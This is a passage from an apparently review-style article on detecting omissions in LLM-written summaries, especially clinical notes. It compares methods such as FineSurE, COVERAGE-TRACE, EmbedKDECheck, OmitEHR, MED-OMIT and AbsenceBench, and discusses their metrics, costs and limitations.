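| An examination of the abdomen | Alert, in no acute distress | Hallucinated | Supported |
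| A follow-up visit in four weeks | Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | Hallucinated | Supported |

Vachhani and colleagues reasonably argue that diagnoses like the first are ordinary clinical reasoning, and that a checker that penalizes them will push models towards less useful notes. But the note states the ulcer as a fact when the doctor was still waiting for the test result. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* counts that certainty as part of the claim, so the claim would probably fail under its rule.

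The referral is harder to accept because the doctor never proposed it. It may be standard care, but a colleague who reads the note will think the doctor suggested it. The same note also suggests an endoscopy that nobody mentioned, although the lenient instructions say to flag any unmentioned procedure. It also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, when the patient said only that they had smoked for about fifteen years. The paper's breakdown of disputed claims covers neither the endoscopy nor the smoking history.

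The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% also gives only limited support to the lenient judge, because the paper reports only the rates, and two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims. The team works for Augnito, a vendor that benefits when a standard finds fewer errors.

Any sensible standard should accept synonyms and brand names. Diagnoses, examination findings and plans deserve more caution, because a clinical note records what the doctor concluded, saw and decided. A doctor can quickly approve an inferred diagnosis, but only if something draws attention to it. A separate label for inferred statements would do that without calling them hallucinations. People may not apply such a label consistently, though, since VeriFact's clinicians agreed poorly on the difference between "not supported" and "not addressed".

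## How is missing source content found?

The note in the clinic example never mentions the penicillin allergy, so a checker that goes through the note statement by statement has nothing to flag. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) suspect that this is why LLM judges do so badly when asked only whether anything is missing, which a later section covers.

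Some omissions leave a vague phrase that a reader can see, such as "a large share" in a summary where the source has "nearly three quarters". *InfoLossQA* (2024) describes each loss in a simplified text as a question and an answer with evidence from the original, and can also mark the simplified passage where the detail disappeared or became vague. When there is no such passage, the search has to start in the source.

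### Testing source facts one at a time

The most direct test reverses the support check by asking whether the output entails each source fact. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to check a summary against a list of key facts. For each fact, GPT-4 answers yes or no and gives the numbers of the summary sentences that express it. The completeness score is recall over the key facts only.

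In one test, GPT-4 gave yes-or-no answers on 2,500 machine-written news summaries for which people had already marked the key facts each included. Its answers agreed with the human labels at 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The three human annotators agreed with one another at 0.66, so there was little room to do better.

Accuracy depended on the list of key facts as well as on the test. GPT-4's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores when people wrote the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. Both figures were higher than the 0.31 for G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates the summary as a whole. The G-Eval figure was for coherence rather than completeness, but versions of G-Eval adapted to completeness also did worse.

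Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use the same covered-or-not judgement for long answers to general questions, with facts retrieved from sources such as Wikipedia. They also give each fact $f$ an importance weight $w_f$, so that a missing allergy can cost more than a missing dog:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_f w_f \cdot \text{covered}(f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An LLM sets the weights by rating how relevant and central each fact is. The next section discusses whether such ratings can be trusted.

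Question answering can also reveal omissions. In *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021), one model writes questions from the source and another tries to answer them from the summary. Recall is the weighted share of questions that can be answered from the summary. In the clinic note example, "What is the patient allergic to?" has no answer in the summary, which reveals the omission. But "What dose of lisinopril does the patient take?" has an answer there, 20 mg, so the dose counts as covered even though it is wrong. Scialom and colleagues accepted this weakness because the alternative at the time, comparing the words of the two answers, would have given "ACL" no credit for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

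### Three completeness metrics compared

Current LLMs can compare the meaning of two answers, which removes that trade-off. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2026) built an entailment metric, a question-answering metric and a much simpler third metric, and ran each with five open LLMs. Each metric takes a user's question, some background texts and an answer, then lists the relevant facts that the answer covers and those it misses. The score is the share of relevant facts covered.

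The entailment metric splits all the texts into atomic facts, drops those with little relevance to the question, and has an LLM judge whether one fact entails another. It merges duplicates and can find the smallest set of facts that would make the answer complete. The number of LLM judgements grows quickly and equals $2RC + C(C-1)$ for $R$ facts in the answer and $C$ in the background texts. A note with 40 facts and a transcript with 300 would need 113,700 judgements, mostly to find duplicates within the transcript.

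The question-answering metric has an LLM write questions from all the texts, answer them from each text separately, and compare answers to the same question. This takes far fewer comparisons, and the LLM has the surrounding text as context when it answers. The third metric, end-to-end, uses a single prompt that gives the LLM the question, the background texts and the answer, and has it write both lists directly.

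The main test used pairs of Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. In one case, the first passage says that Microsoft Office 2013 doesn't work on Windows Server 2022, the second says that it does, and the answer says only "yes". All three metrics correctly listed "does not work" as missing. The question-answering metric also checked whether Office works on Windows 11, which wasn't part of the question.

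People had labelled each answer by whether it reflected both passages, one or neither, and a metric passed if its score was 1, something in between, or 0. Averaged over this dataset and a second one with synthetic contradictions, the best end-to-end version matched the labels 85% of the time and the best question-answering version 81%. This is a loose standard, since an answer that reflects one passage can score 0.1 or 0.9 and still pass. Dejl and colleagues therefore also checked the lists themselves by hand for 50 answers, without knowing which metric had produced which list:

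| Metric | Lists with no errors | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 48% | A map of which facts imply which | High cost; many wrong verdicts, because the LLM sees each fact without its context |
| Question answering | 66% | Detailed results that hardly depend on the choice of LLM | Facts that no question covers; some duplicates |
| End-to-end | 88% | The fewest errors and the lowest cost | Detail, and consistency from one LLM to another |

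The end-to-end metric, the simplest method, worked best on short texts. On the second dataset, which has longer texts, it sometimes failed to match a source statement with its paraphrase, and question answering did better with three of the five LLMs.

I would be cautious about applying these results to a clinic transcript. To save computing, an LLM summarized the background texts before the metrics were applied, so any fact lost in the summary could not be listed as missing. The metrics also used a specific question to define what was relevant, and a clinical note has no such question. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that LLM judges rating the completeness of medical chatbot answers did no better than chance on one dataset (AUROC 0.49 to 0.56).

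Scores from different metrics also aren't comparable. Answers from gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 on the question-answering metric and 0.83 on the end-to-end metric, probably because the questions picked out smaller details.

### Looking for source words with no neighbours in the summary

All of these tests use a language model at every step. EmbedKDECheck, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, runs on an ordinary laptop processor. It works in five steps:

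1. Turn every word of the source and the summary into a list of numbers (a vector), as SapBERT does with medical terms.
2. Reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions.
3. Fit a density $\hat{f}$ to the summary's vectors with a method called kernel density estimation. The density is high near many summary words and low far from all of them.
4. Score each source word $x$ by how low the density is at its position, relative to the lowest density at any summary word $y$:

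$$\text{omission score}(x) = \frac{\min_{y} \hat{f}(y)}{\hat{f}(x)}$$

5. Take the highest word score as the score for the whole summary, and flag the summary if it exceeds a threshold.

In the paper's example, the source reads "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection" and the summary reads "The patient underwent surgery." The words "hepatectomy" (removal of part of the liver) and "infection" are far from anything in the summary, so they get high scores and a reviewer can see where to look.

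The method compares words without considering what the text says about them, so it probably misses the same errors as entity comparison. A summary containing "showed postoperative infection" would have nearly all the right words. The method also doesn't measure importance, so in the clinic example, "dog" would probably score at least as high as "penicillin".

French privacy law ruled out real patient records, so the researchers started from 50 anonymized reports and had GPT-4 write variants of them. This gave 674 synthetic reports averaging 353 words. For each report, GPT-4 wrote one summary from the full text and another from a copy with about half the sentences removed at random. Two surgeons checked 90 of the pairs and agreed with 95% of the labels.

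EmbedKDECheck had a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.91 at separating the complete summaries from the incomplete ones. The next-best method, which compared each summary with eight others that GPT-4 wrote for the same report, had an F1 of 0.85. Two GPT-4 judges had an F1 of 0.80 because they flagged too many complete summaries. Flagging every summary as incomplete would give an F1 of about 0.67.

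This test is easy because half of each report is missing. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose that amount because smaller cuts often produced minor omissions or none, and they acknowledge that subtle omissions may be harder to detect. They also tuned the threshold and other settings on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. All the reports derive from the same 50, so most test reports must have had close variants in the tuning set.

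### Changing the source and rescoring the summary

The third approach measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary, and whether that probability changes after an edit to the source. In *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) used this to test whether the source supports the summary. They hid the parts of the source related to the summary's key words and measured how much less probable those words became. If a word's probability hardly changed, the word probably didn't come from the source.

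*COVERAGE-TRACE* uses it to test coverage. It takes one source fact $f$, replaces it with a plausible alternative, and scores the same summary again. The score $\ell$ is the same average log-probability per token that contrastive conditioning uses for translations, but the edit replaces a fact instead of deleting a phrase. If $X$ is the source, $X'$ the edited source and $S$ the summary, the result of the test is the change in that score:

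$$\Delta(S; f) = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

If the summary states the fact, it no longer fits the edited source, so its score falls and $\Delta$ is large. If the summary leaves the fact out, the edit should make little difference to the score, so a $\Delta$ close to zero is evidence of an omission.

In one example from the paper, a speaker at a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the figure and the other says "a large share". The test replaces the figure in the source with "two thirds", "one half" and "one third" in turn and averages $\Delta$ over the three changes. The average was 0.081 higher for the summary with the figure, as it should be.

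The test set had 80 such pairs, built from summaries of meetings. In each pair, one summary included the target fact and the other was the same text with that fact removed or blurred. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did the scoring. The AUROC figures below show how well $\Delta$ separated the summaries that lacked the fact from those that included it:

| Edit to the source | AUROC, lowest to highest of the four models |
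|---|---|
| Replace the target fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the target fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the target fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement that belongs to a different pair | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the target fact once, then subtract the effect of rewording it | 0.591–0.624 |

The best method that used only the texts, a small entailment model, had an AUROC of 0.640. Shuffled replacements and unrelated deletions were close to chance, which is good evidence that the signal comes from the target fact rather than from disturbing the source in general. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so inventing plausible alternatives may be unnecessary.

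The last row is the most important. Rewording "nearly three quarters" in the source as "almost 75%" leaves the fact unchanged, so it shouldn't affect a test of coverage. But it can make a summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" less probable. Subtracting the average effect of such rewordings removed most of the advantage over chance.

This implies that the raw score partly measures whether the summary reuses the source's words. A summary that states a fact in different words could appear to omit it, and LLMs often reword things. The adjusted scores were also no better than the entailment model's 0.640, and about the same as the 0.609 from counting how many of the fact's words appear in the summary. Some of the drop may be noise, since the adjustment subtracts one imprecise measurement from another. The adjusted scores also cover only 76 of the pairs, so they aren't exactly comparable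 with the row for a single replacement.

There are other reasons to treat the headline result carefully. An automated check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding those pairs barely changed the results. In the printed examples, the "omitted" version is usually only vaguer ("several years" for "two years"), and none is like a clinical note that never mentions a patient's allergy. The models received only 3,500 characters of each source, roughly 600 words, which is a small part of a typical meeting transcript.

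Averaging several replacements also helps less than the table suggests. For one of the models, Falcon-7B, the main single-replacement result was 0.779 and the full set scored 0.825, but single replacements picked at random averaged 0.809. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from an unlucky first choice of replacement.

A score of 0.640 is also a low bar, because none of the competing methods used a strong current LLM to judge whether the summary states the target fact. The closest method adapted the judgement from Jafari and colleagues, combining a 14-billion-parameter model's output with the entailment score, and reached 0.622.

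### Why EmbedKDECheck scored 0.91 in one paper and 0.501 in another

*COVERAGE-TRACE* also tested an English version of EmbedKDECheck, which had an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. The method had an F1 of 0.91 in its own paper. The difference in measures explains little of this gap, because a detector that ranks at random couldn't reach an F1 of 0.91 on a balanced test set.

The two tests had very little in common:

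| | Original test | *COVERAGE-TRACE* test |
|---|---|---|
| Language and texts | French hospital reports | English meetings |
| Missing content | About half the source sentences | One fact, often only blurred |
| Implementation | The researchers' own | A local adaptation |

The original word vectors came from a model tuned on 32 million words of text from the researchers' hospital. An English version needs different vectors, and Oukelmoun and colleagues say the method depends heavily on vector quality. The number of dimensions and the smoothness of the density also need tuning for each kind of text.

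The scoring rule may matter even more. EmbedKDECheck scores a summary by its single worst source word. The two summaries in a *COVERAGE-TRACE* pair differ by only a phrase, and both leave out most of the meeting. The worst word is probably an unrelated term that neither summary mentions, so their scores would be nearly identical. If the adaptation kept this rule, we should expect an AUROC close to 0.5.

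The 0.501 doesn't refute the French result, which nobody has rerun with the original vectors on smaller omissions, but it does point to a limitation. A summary that lacks one allergy is more like the second test than the first, so the 0.91 gives a hospital very little evidence about whether the method would catch that omission.

### Access, cost and naming the missing fact

| Method | Access it needs | Cost for one output | Does it name the missing fact? |
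|---|---|---|---|
| Key-fact list (*FineSurE*) | The output, a list of facts and an LLM | One prompt, plus one to extract the facts if nobody supplies them | Yes, and it locates the facts that are present |
| Entailment between all facts | Both texts and an LLM | Thousands of judgements for a long source | Yes |
| Question answering | Both texts and an LLM | Several prompts, plus comparisons of answers | Yes, as a question and its answer |
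| End-to-end | Both texts and an LLM that can read them together | One prompt | Yes, in a plain list |
| EmbedKDECheck | Both texts and word vectors | A tiny amount of ordinary processor time | Only single words |
| *COVERAGE-TRACE* | Both texts and a model that reveals token probabilities | One scoring pass, plus one for each replacement of each fact | It tests a fact that someone has already named |

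EmbedKDECheck's developers estimate that it needs about 40,000 times less computation than one of the GPT-4 judges they tested. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the difference is clearly very large. The method also keeps patient data on the hospital's own machine, which was a major reason for building it.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* doesn't need the probabilities of the model that wrote the summary, so a hospital with a commercial scribe could score its notes with an open model. But testing 50 source facts with three replacements each would take 151 passes over the source and the note, and a person or model would have to write the 150 replacements. Preselecting source content reduces the work for any method that tests facts separately. For example, Lin and colleagues train a model to predict which sentences clinicians would include, so they don't need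 an expensive LLM judge to decide this again for every new summary.

As with hallucinations, a result that identifies the specific error helps a reviewer most. A high score on the word "penicillin" is a useful hint, but the doctor still has to find the sentence it came from. A low $\Delta$ is harder to use, because the note could have either omitted the allergy or worded it differently. On present evidence, the first choice should be a list of source facts with an explicit verdict on each, with the likelihood test used at most as a second check on doubtful ones.

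## Which omissions matter?

Most of what a summary leaves out should be left out, so a checker that tests only coverage will list a serious omission, such as a penicillin allergy, among many trivial ones, such as a mention of a dog. The checker also needs to estimate how important each omission is. Researchers have based that estimate on earlier human-written summaries, the missing fact's effect on a later decision, a written severity scale, or an LLM's own rating of importance.

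### Labels from human-written summaries

Anyone who writes a summary chooses what to keep, and software can learn from those choices. Reiter mentions an early relative of this approach, the Pyramid method of 2004, which checks a summary against a list of content that should be there. Zou and colleagues used human-written summaries to label omissions automatically in five collections of dialogues, including chats, emails, meetings and customer-service exchanges. Their program works in three steps:

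1. Find the utterances whose words best match the human summary, and separately those that best match the model's summary.
2. Mark an utterance as omitted if it matches only the human summary. If it matches both, mark it when it shares a content word with the human summary that the model's summary lacks.
3. When several marked utterances have the same missing words, keep only the first.

Three annotators checked the labels for 1,000 summaries and accepted about 95% of them. But the labels depend on what one writer chose to include in the human summary. In one chat, two friends worry about a woman named May, who seems depressed and refuses to see a specialist. The human summary leaves out her refusal. If a model's summary did the same, the program would find no omission, although the refusal helps explain why the friends want advice.

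A new dialogue has no human summary, so Zou and colleagues also trained small language models to find omissions without one. The best F1 was 0.51 on emails and 0.41 on meetings. Omissions were harder to detect in better summaries. On chats, the strongest detector had an F1 of 0.56 for the weakest summarizer and 0.38 for one of the best summarizers. Some of that drop is expected, because good summaries have fewer omissions to find.

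A detector trained on customer-service exchanges recovered 15% of the missing words in meetings, compared with 53% for one trained on meetings. These detectors are several years old, but the result still suggests that what counts as important in one kind of conversation may be a poor guide to what counts as important in another.

### OmitEHR: learning from 5,000 hospital stays

Hospitals have a huge supply of human-written summaries. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which includes a narrative of the stay called the brief hospital course. Lin and colleagues used these narratives from 5,000 internal medicine stays at one academic hospital to build OmitEHR, which works as follows:

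1. **Label.** GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the patient's notes with the doctor's narrative. It found that the narratives directly stated 5.9% of the sentences and were indirectly related to another 30.5%. Both groups count as important.
2. **Train.** A small language model for clinical text turns each sentence into numbers. The system adds details such as the sentence's position, its section heading and how often it recurs. A second network then reads the sentences of a stay together and estimates the probability that a doctor would include each one's content.
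3. **Rank.** For a new stay, the system keeps the 100 sentences with the highest probabilities, without duplicates.
4. **Check coverage.** An LLM compares those 100 sentences with the LLM-written summary. Any sentence unrelated to every claim in the summary becomes a candidate omission.

If $S$ is the set of source sentences, the last two steps amount to:

$$\text{candidates} = \text{Top}_{100}(S) \cap \{s \in S : \text{coverage}(s) = 0\}$$

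In a trial on 25 stays, 624 of the 2,500 top-ranked sentences failed the coverage check, about 25 per summary. The system orders these by importance, so a reviewer can stop after the first few.

Lin and colleagues tested the ranking on 750 stays that they had kept out of training:

| How the sentences were ranked | AUROC | Share of important sentences in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By length | 0.593 | 36.0% |
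| By a simple classifier that uses only the words | 0.767 | 47.6% |
| By GPT-5-mini, asked to judge importance | 0.806 | 51.9% |
| By OmitEHR | 0.828 | 52.2% |

As the last column shows, nearly half of the important sentences never reach the coverage check, which is a serious limit. The loss is probably smaller than it looks, because hospital notes are repetitive and a dropped sentence may have a near-copy in the top 100. The definition of "important" is also broad. When Lin and colleagues retrained the model to find only content that the doctor had directly stated, the top 100 included 78.5% of it.

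OmitEHR's lead of 0.022 over the LLM judge is weak evidence that it is better at identifying what matters, because GPT-5-mini produced both OmitEHR's training labels and the test labels. Two clinicians independently labelled 300 of the sentences and agreed with each other on 81.0%, but GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs on only 70.7% and 68.7%. The judge scored higher than OmitEHR against the clinicians' labels, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.820, though this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

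### What clinicians made of the candidates

A blinded review provides better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries for 25 stays. Lin and colleagues ran two detectors on them, OmitEHR and an otherwise identical version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every source sentence. Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates from each detector for each stay.

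| | OmitEHR | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage over the judge came from candidates ranked below the first. At least one clinician confirmed the top candidate in 48% of stays for OmitEHR and 52% for the judge. Across the top five candidates, the confirmed share was 64.0% for OmitEHR and 38.4% for the judge. On these results, a hospital that showed its doctors only one possible omission per summary would have little reason to prefer OmitEHR.

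The absolute counts are less reliable than the comparison between the two detectors. The reviewers saw no decoys, such as content that the summary already covered, so the study can't show how readily they accept a bad candidate. Each candidate also came with a short explanation by another LLM, which was told not to give a verdict but to describe what the summary failed to state. This could make a candidate look more like an omission. Both detectors' candidates came with these explanations, so this doesn't obviously favour OmitEHR.

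Lin and colleagues did not measure recall, which would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay and list everything important that the summary lacked. Their review therefore shows how many of the candidates were real omissions, but not how many other omissions the system missed.

Checking a summary with OmitEHR took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the coverage checker or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The check cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much when the same LLM also judged the importance of every sentence. That gap should widen for longer records, because OmitEHR sends at most 100 sentences to the LLM. Labelling all 5,000 stays was a one-time cost of $678.

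### Past summaries have omissions too

A model trained on doctors' summaries also learns what doctors leave out. One doctor's lapse among thousands of summaries will have little effect, but a habit many doctors share will affect what the model learns. If doctors at a hospital rarely write down why they stopped a drug, the model will learn to treat the reason as unimportant.

Human-written notes can have many such gaps. Fox and colleagues had an LLM compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. In every note, it found at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's care or a reader's understanding of the patient. Many were missing facts, which averaged 5.8 per note in the British collection and 4.1 in the American one. The true figures may be lower, since a single model did the audit under a strict standard and the British notes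 are brief by design. Even so, we can't assume that such notes include everything that matters.

Where doctors record a fact can also affect its score. Suppose a hospital keeps allergies in a separate list, so its doctors rarely repeat them in the narrative. A model trained on the narratives could then give the penicillin allergy a low score, even though every doctor there considers it vital.

### Weighing a fact by its effect on a diagnosis

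Another approach asks what a doctor would conclude without the missing fact. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, applied it to the part of a clinical note that records the patient's own account. Doctors use this part to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. MED-OMIT simulates that step with GPT-4:

1. Extract the facts from the conversation and find those that the note leaves out, wholly or in part.
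2. Draw up a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions from the full conversation.
3. Grade each fact by how much the diagnosis depends on it. A critical fact gets 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
4. For each condition, group the facts that support it or count against it, putting facts that point to the same bodily process together. Each fact in a group of $n$ gets $1/n$.

The fourth step protects facts that have no substitute. If fever and chills both point to an infection, a note that mentions only one of them still gives the doctor a clue, so each gets 1/2. A fact that is the only sign of a rare condition gets 1, even if the condition is unlikely. Each omitted fact $f$ keeps its highest value, and the note's score is the total:

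$$\text{score} = \sum_{f \in \text{omissions}} \max\left(i_f, \frac{1}{n_1}, \dots, \frac{1}{n_k}\right)$$

Here $i_f$ is the grade from step 3, and $n_1$ to $n_k$ are the sizes of the groups that contain the fact.

In the clinic example, "no fever" counts against an infection as the cause of the headache. If no other fact in its group does, it scores 1. The penicillin allergy neither supports nor rules out any likely cause of a headache, so it would probably score 0.1, the same as the detail about the dog. An allergy matters when the doctor chooses a treatment, but MED-OMIT simulates only the diagnosis.

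One of the paper's examples also looks doubtful. A woman with heart failure comes in with fatigue, dizziness and a low haemoglobin level, and the note omits five facts. The missing haemoglobin result scores 1 and her two cheeseburgers score 0.1, which is sensible. But her statement that she isn't short of breath and can lie flat at night also scores 0.1. A doctor would want to know that about a patient with heart failure and some swelling in her legs, because breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign that heart failure is getting worse.

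The weights also didn't change the ranking when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight LLMs as note writers. GPT-4 did best, with 3.72 omissions per note and a weighted score of 2.41, and Llama 2 did worst, with 9.82 and 6.45. Weighted scores and omission counts put the models in the same order because the average omission weighed between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model. The weights may still help a reviewer decide which omission in a single note to look at first.

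Three doctors checked 330 of the facts and agreed with GPT-4's importance grade for 89.3%. They saw the model's grade before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. On a separate set of 51 facts, all three gave the same grade 78% of the time.

### A written severity scale, and what kappa measures

A third option is to write down what makes an omission serious. Fox and colleagues did this because they wanted to test detectors on omissions of known severity, and models disagreed about severity when they had no written standard. Two successive models from one family gave the same grade (critical, supporting or peripheral) to 66% of 171 details, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.177.

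Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which the graders agree. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is the share they would agree on if each kept the same mix of grades but handed them out at random. When two graders both use one grade often, they will agree often by luck. A kappa of 0.177 with 66% agreement implies an expected agreement of about 58.7%:

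$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.587}{1 - 0.587} \approx 0.177$$

The two models agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from one model grading details as more important than the other did. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

The written scale has the grader ask these questions in order:

1. Would the next clinician to read the note act differently because of the error? If so, it is critical.
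2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. If none of these applies, it is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one. The scale's examples of critical omissions include a drug allergy and a negative finding that justified the doctor's decision, such as the absence of heart symptoms in a patient treated for muscle pain. Its examples of peripheral omissions include small talk.

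With the written scale, two models from different families graded 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.662, up from 0.177. That rise can't all be attributed to the scale, because the models and the details had also changed. In a fairer comparison, Fox and colleagues added the scale but kept the original way of matching details, and kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. The scale made at least one model stricter, and the share of details that model graded critical rose from 51% to 64%. Two clinicians later applied the scale to 32 errors from real AI-written notes. Their grades matched the models' in 25 cases and were one step away in the other seven. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and one of the clinicians was an author.

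### Asking an LLM what matters

The simplest method is to ask an LLM to rate each piece of source content. Bedi and colleagues have GPT-5-mini grade every source sentence five times as essential, relevant or not relevant, and average the results. They choose the cut-offs for importance and coverage together, which a later section explains. The method needs no past summaries and no training, but the LLM has to grade the whole source for each document. For their longest records, which averaged 359 sentences, Bedi and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.87 per document, most of it for judging importance.

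*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reasons to be careful with such ratings. The researchers had 13 LLMs summarize the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each summary. Content that remains in the short summaries is presumably what the model treats as important. They also asked the models and 18 experts to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

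The models' summaries were very consistent from one run to the next, but their importance ratings often weren't. The ratings also matched the summaries only moderately, with a correlation of at most 0.56. In one example about clinical trials, the model rated statistical results 4.0 out of 5, but its summaries implied a rating of 2.5. All three physicians rated them 5. An LLM can therefore omit content that it would rate as important if asked, which supports running a separate check.

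The ratings still matched the experts' views only moderately well. GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.53, but it is an old model and newer ones may do better. The experts also rated general questions, such as what treatment a trial tested, rather than individual facts about a patient.

A human-written summary seems to help a judge considerably, but a judge checking a new summary doesn't have one. To create labels for testing their system, Bedi and colleagues showed GPT-5 the human-written summary of each document and asked which source sentences belonged in a good summary. On doctor–patient conversations, its labels agreed with clinicians' as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (both F1 scores were 0.91). On hospital notes, GPT-5's F1 with clinicians was 0.88, compared with 0.94 between clinicians.

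### Clinicians disagree about importance

The clinicians in that study agreed well about importance, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.90. But they were grading every sentence, and many sentences are easy to grade. They agreed less about which sentences were omissions. In 15 doctor–patient conversations, one clinician found 27 omissions and the other found 31, and only 21 were the same.

OmitEHR's two clinician reviewers had a harder task because they saw only sentences that a detector had ranked highly and that seemed to be missing from the summary. They gave the same verdict on 72.0% of OmitEHR's candidates and 73.6% of the LLM judge's, but the kappas were 0.43 and 0.18. Both clinicians rejected most of the judge's candidates, so they would have agreed on about 68% of that list by chance. The most common reason for rejecting a candidate was also importance. At least one clinician rejected 179 of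 OmitEHR's candidates, and 146 of those were rejected by a clinician who considered the content clinically unimportant.

Experts in other fields can disagree even more. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the average correlation between experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Five astrophysicists rated whether a summary should explain how a study fits into its field. Two gave this the lowest score because an expert reader would already know it, and one gave it a 4, so they seem to have had different readers in mind.

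### Important to whom, and for what?

The methods can also disagree about the same fact. This table shows how three of them would probably treat the facts missing from the clinic note. These are predictions from how the methods work, not test results:

| Missing fact | Model trained on past hospital narratives | Effect on the diagnosis | Written severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Could be low, if doctors list allergies elsewhere | Low | Critical |
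| No fever | Depends on how often doctors mention absent symptoms | High, if little else counts against an infection | Critical if the doctor's plan relied on it, otherwise probably supporting |
| Has a dog | Low | Low | Peripheral |

The allergy row is the most worrying, because two of the three methods could rank the allergy near the dog. A clinic that wants allergies in every note shouldn't rely on a ranking to catch missing ones.

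Whether the fever is important depends on the reader. A doctor taking over the patient's care needs to know about it, but a pharmacist checking the lisinopril dose probably doesn't. Reiter argues that a text should contain what its reader needs for its purpose, and that adding unimportant content can make it less useful. A checker that marks every omitted fact as important, just to be safe, can therefore make the text worse if its suggestions are followed.

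Even the patient's dog could matter, because someone needs to feed it if the patient lives alone and has to go into hospital that night. Schumacher and colleagues give similar examples. A trip to Vermont is trivial unless the doctor suspects Lyme disease, and a fondness for iceberg lettuce could be a clue to a *Listeria* infection.

A clinic can specify the reader and purpose in an LLM judge's instructions, whereas a trained model needs suitable examples. Lin and colleagues propose giving OmitEHR the reader's specialty and clinical question as inputs, so that a cardiologist and a surgeon could get different lists of omissions from the same record.

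## Why do language models miss omissions, and what helps?

An LLM checking a text often fails to notice that a fact is missing, even when the fact is clearly important. In the simplest demonstration, the model only has to find deleted lines, without judging whether they matter.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave LLMs an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked for a list of the missing lines. The test has 4,302 items in three domains:

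| Domain | What the researchers deleted | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Lines from poems of 100 to 1,000 lines | 87.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Number sequences | Numbers from rising, falling or shuffled sequences | 96.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| GitHub pull requests | Changed lines from proposed software edits | 40.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average (71.2%), followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (69.6%), both with reasoning turned on. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. A short conventional program could solve every item by comparing the two documents line by line.

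Three of the models also took a version of the test with lines added instead of deleted. They scored about 99.5% on poetry and 86% to 97% on pull requests, on average 56.9 points higher than for deletions. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect, because the added lines came from Harry Potter material and the prompt stated this. A model could spot such lines in a pull request without comparing the two documents. Adding lines of the same kind as the rest would have been a fairer test.

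The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a long run of missing lines in one go, but has to stop and start when the missing lines are scattered. This is discouraging for anyone using a model to check whether a note has left out a single allergy.

Newer models have beaten some of these results. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making evaluations easier to reproduce, reran the test on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poetry. On pull requests it scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on which of two implementations was used. It listed an average of 26 lines per item as missing with one and 13 with the other, when the true average was under four. Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 2025 averages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

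### Is attention the cause?

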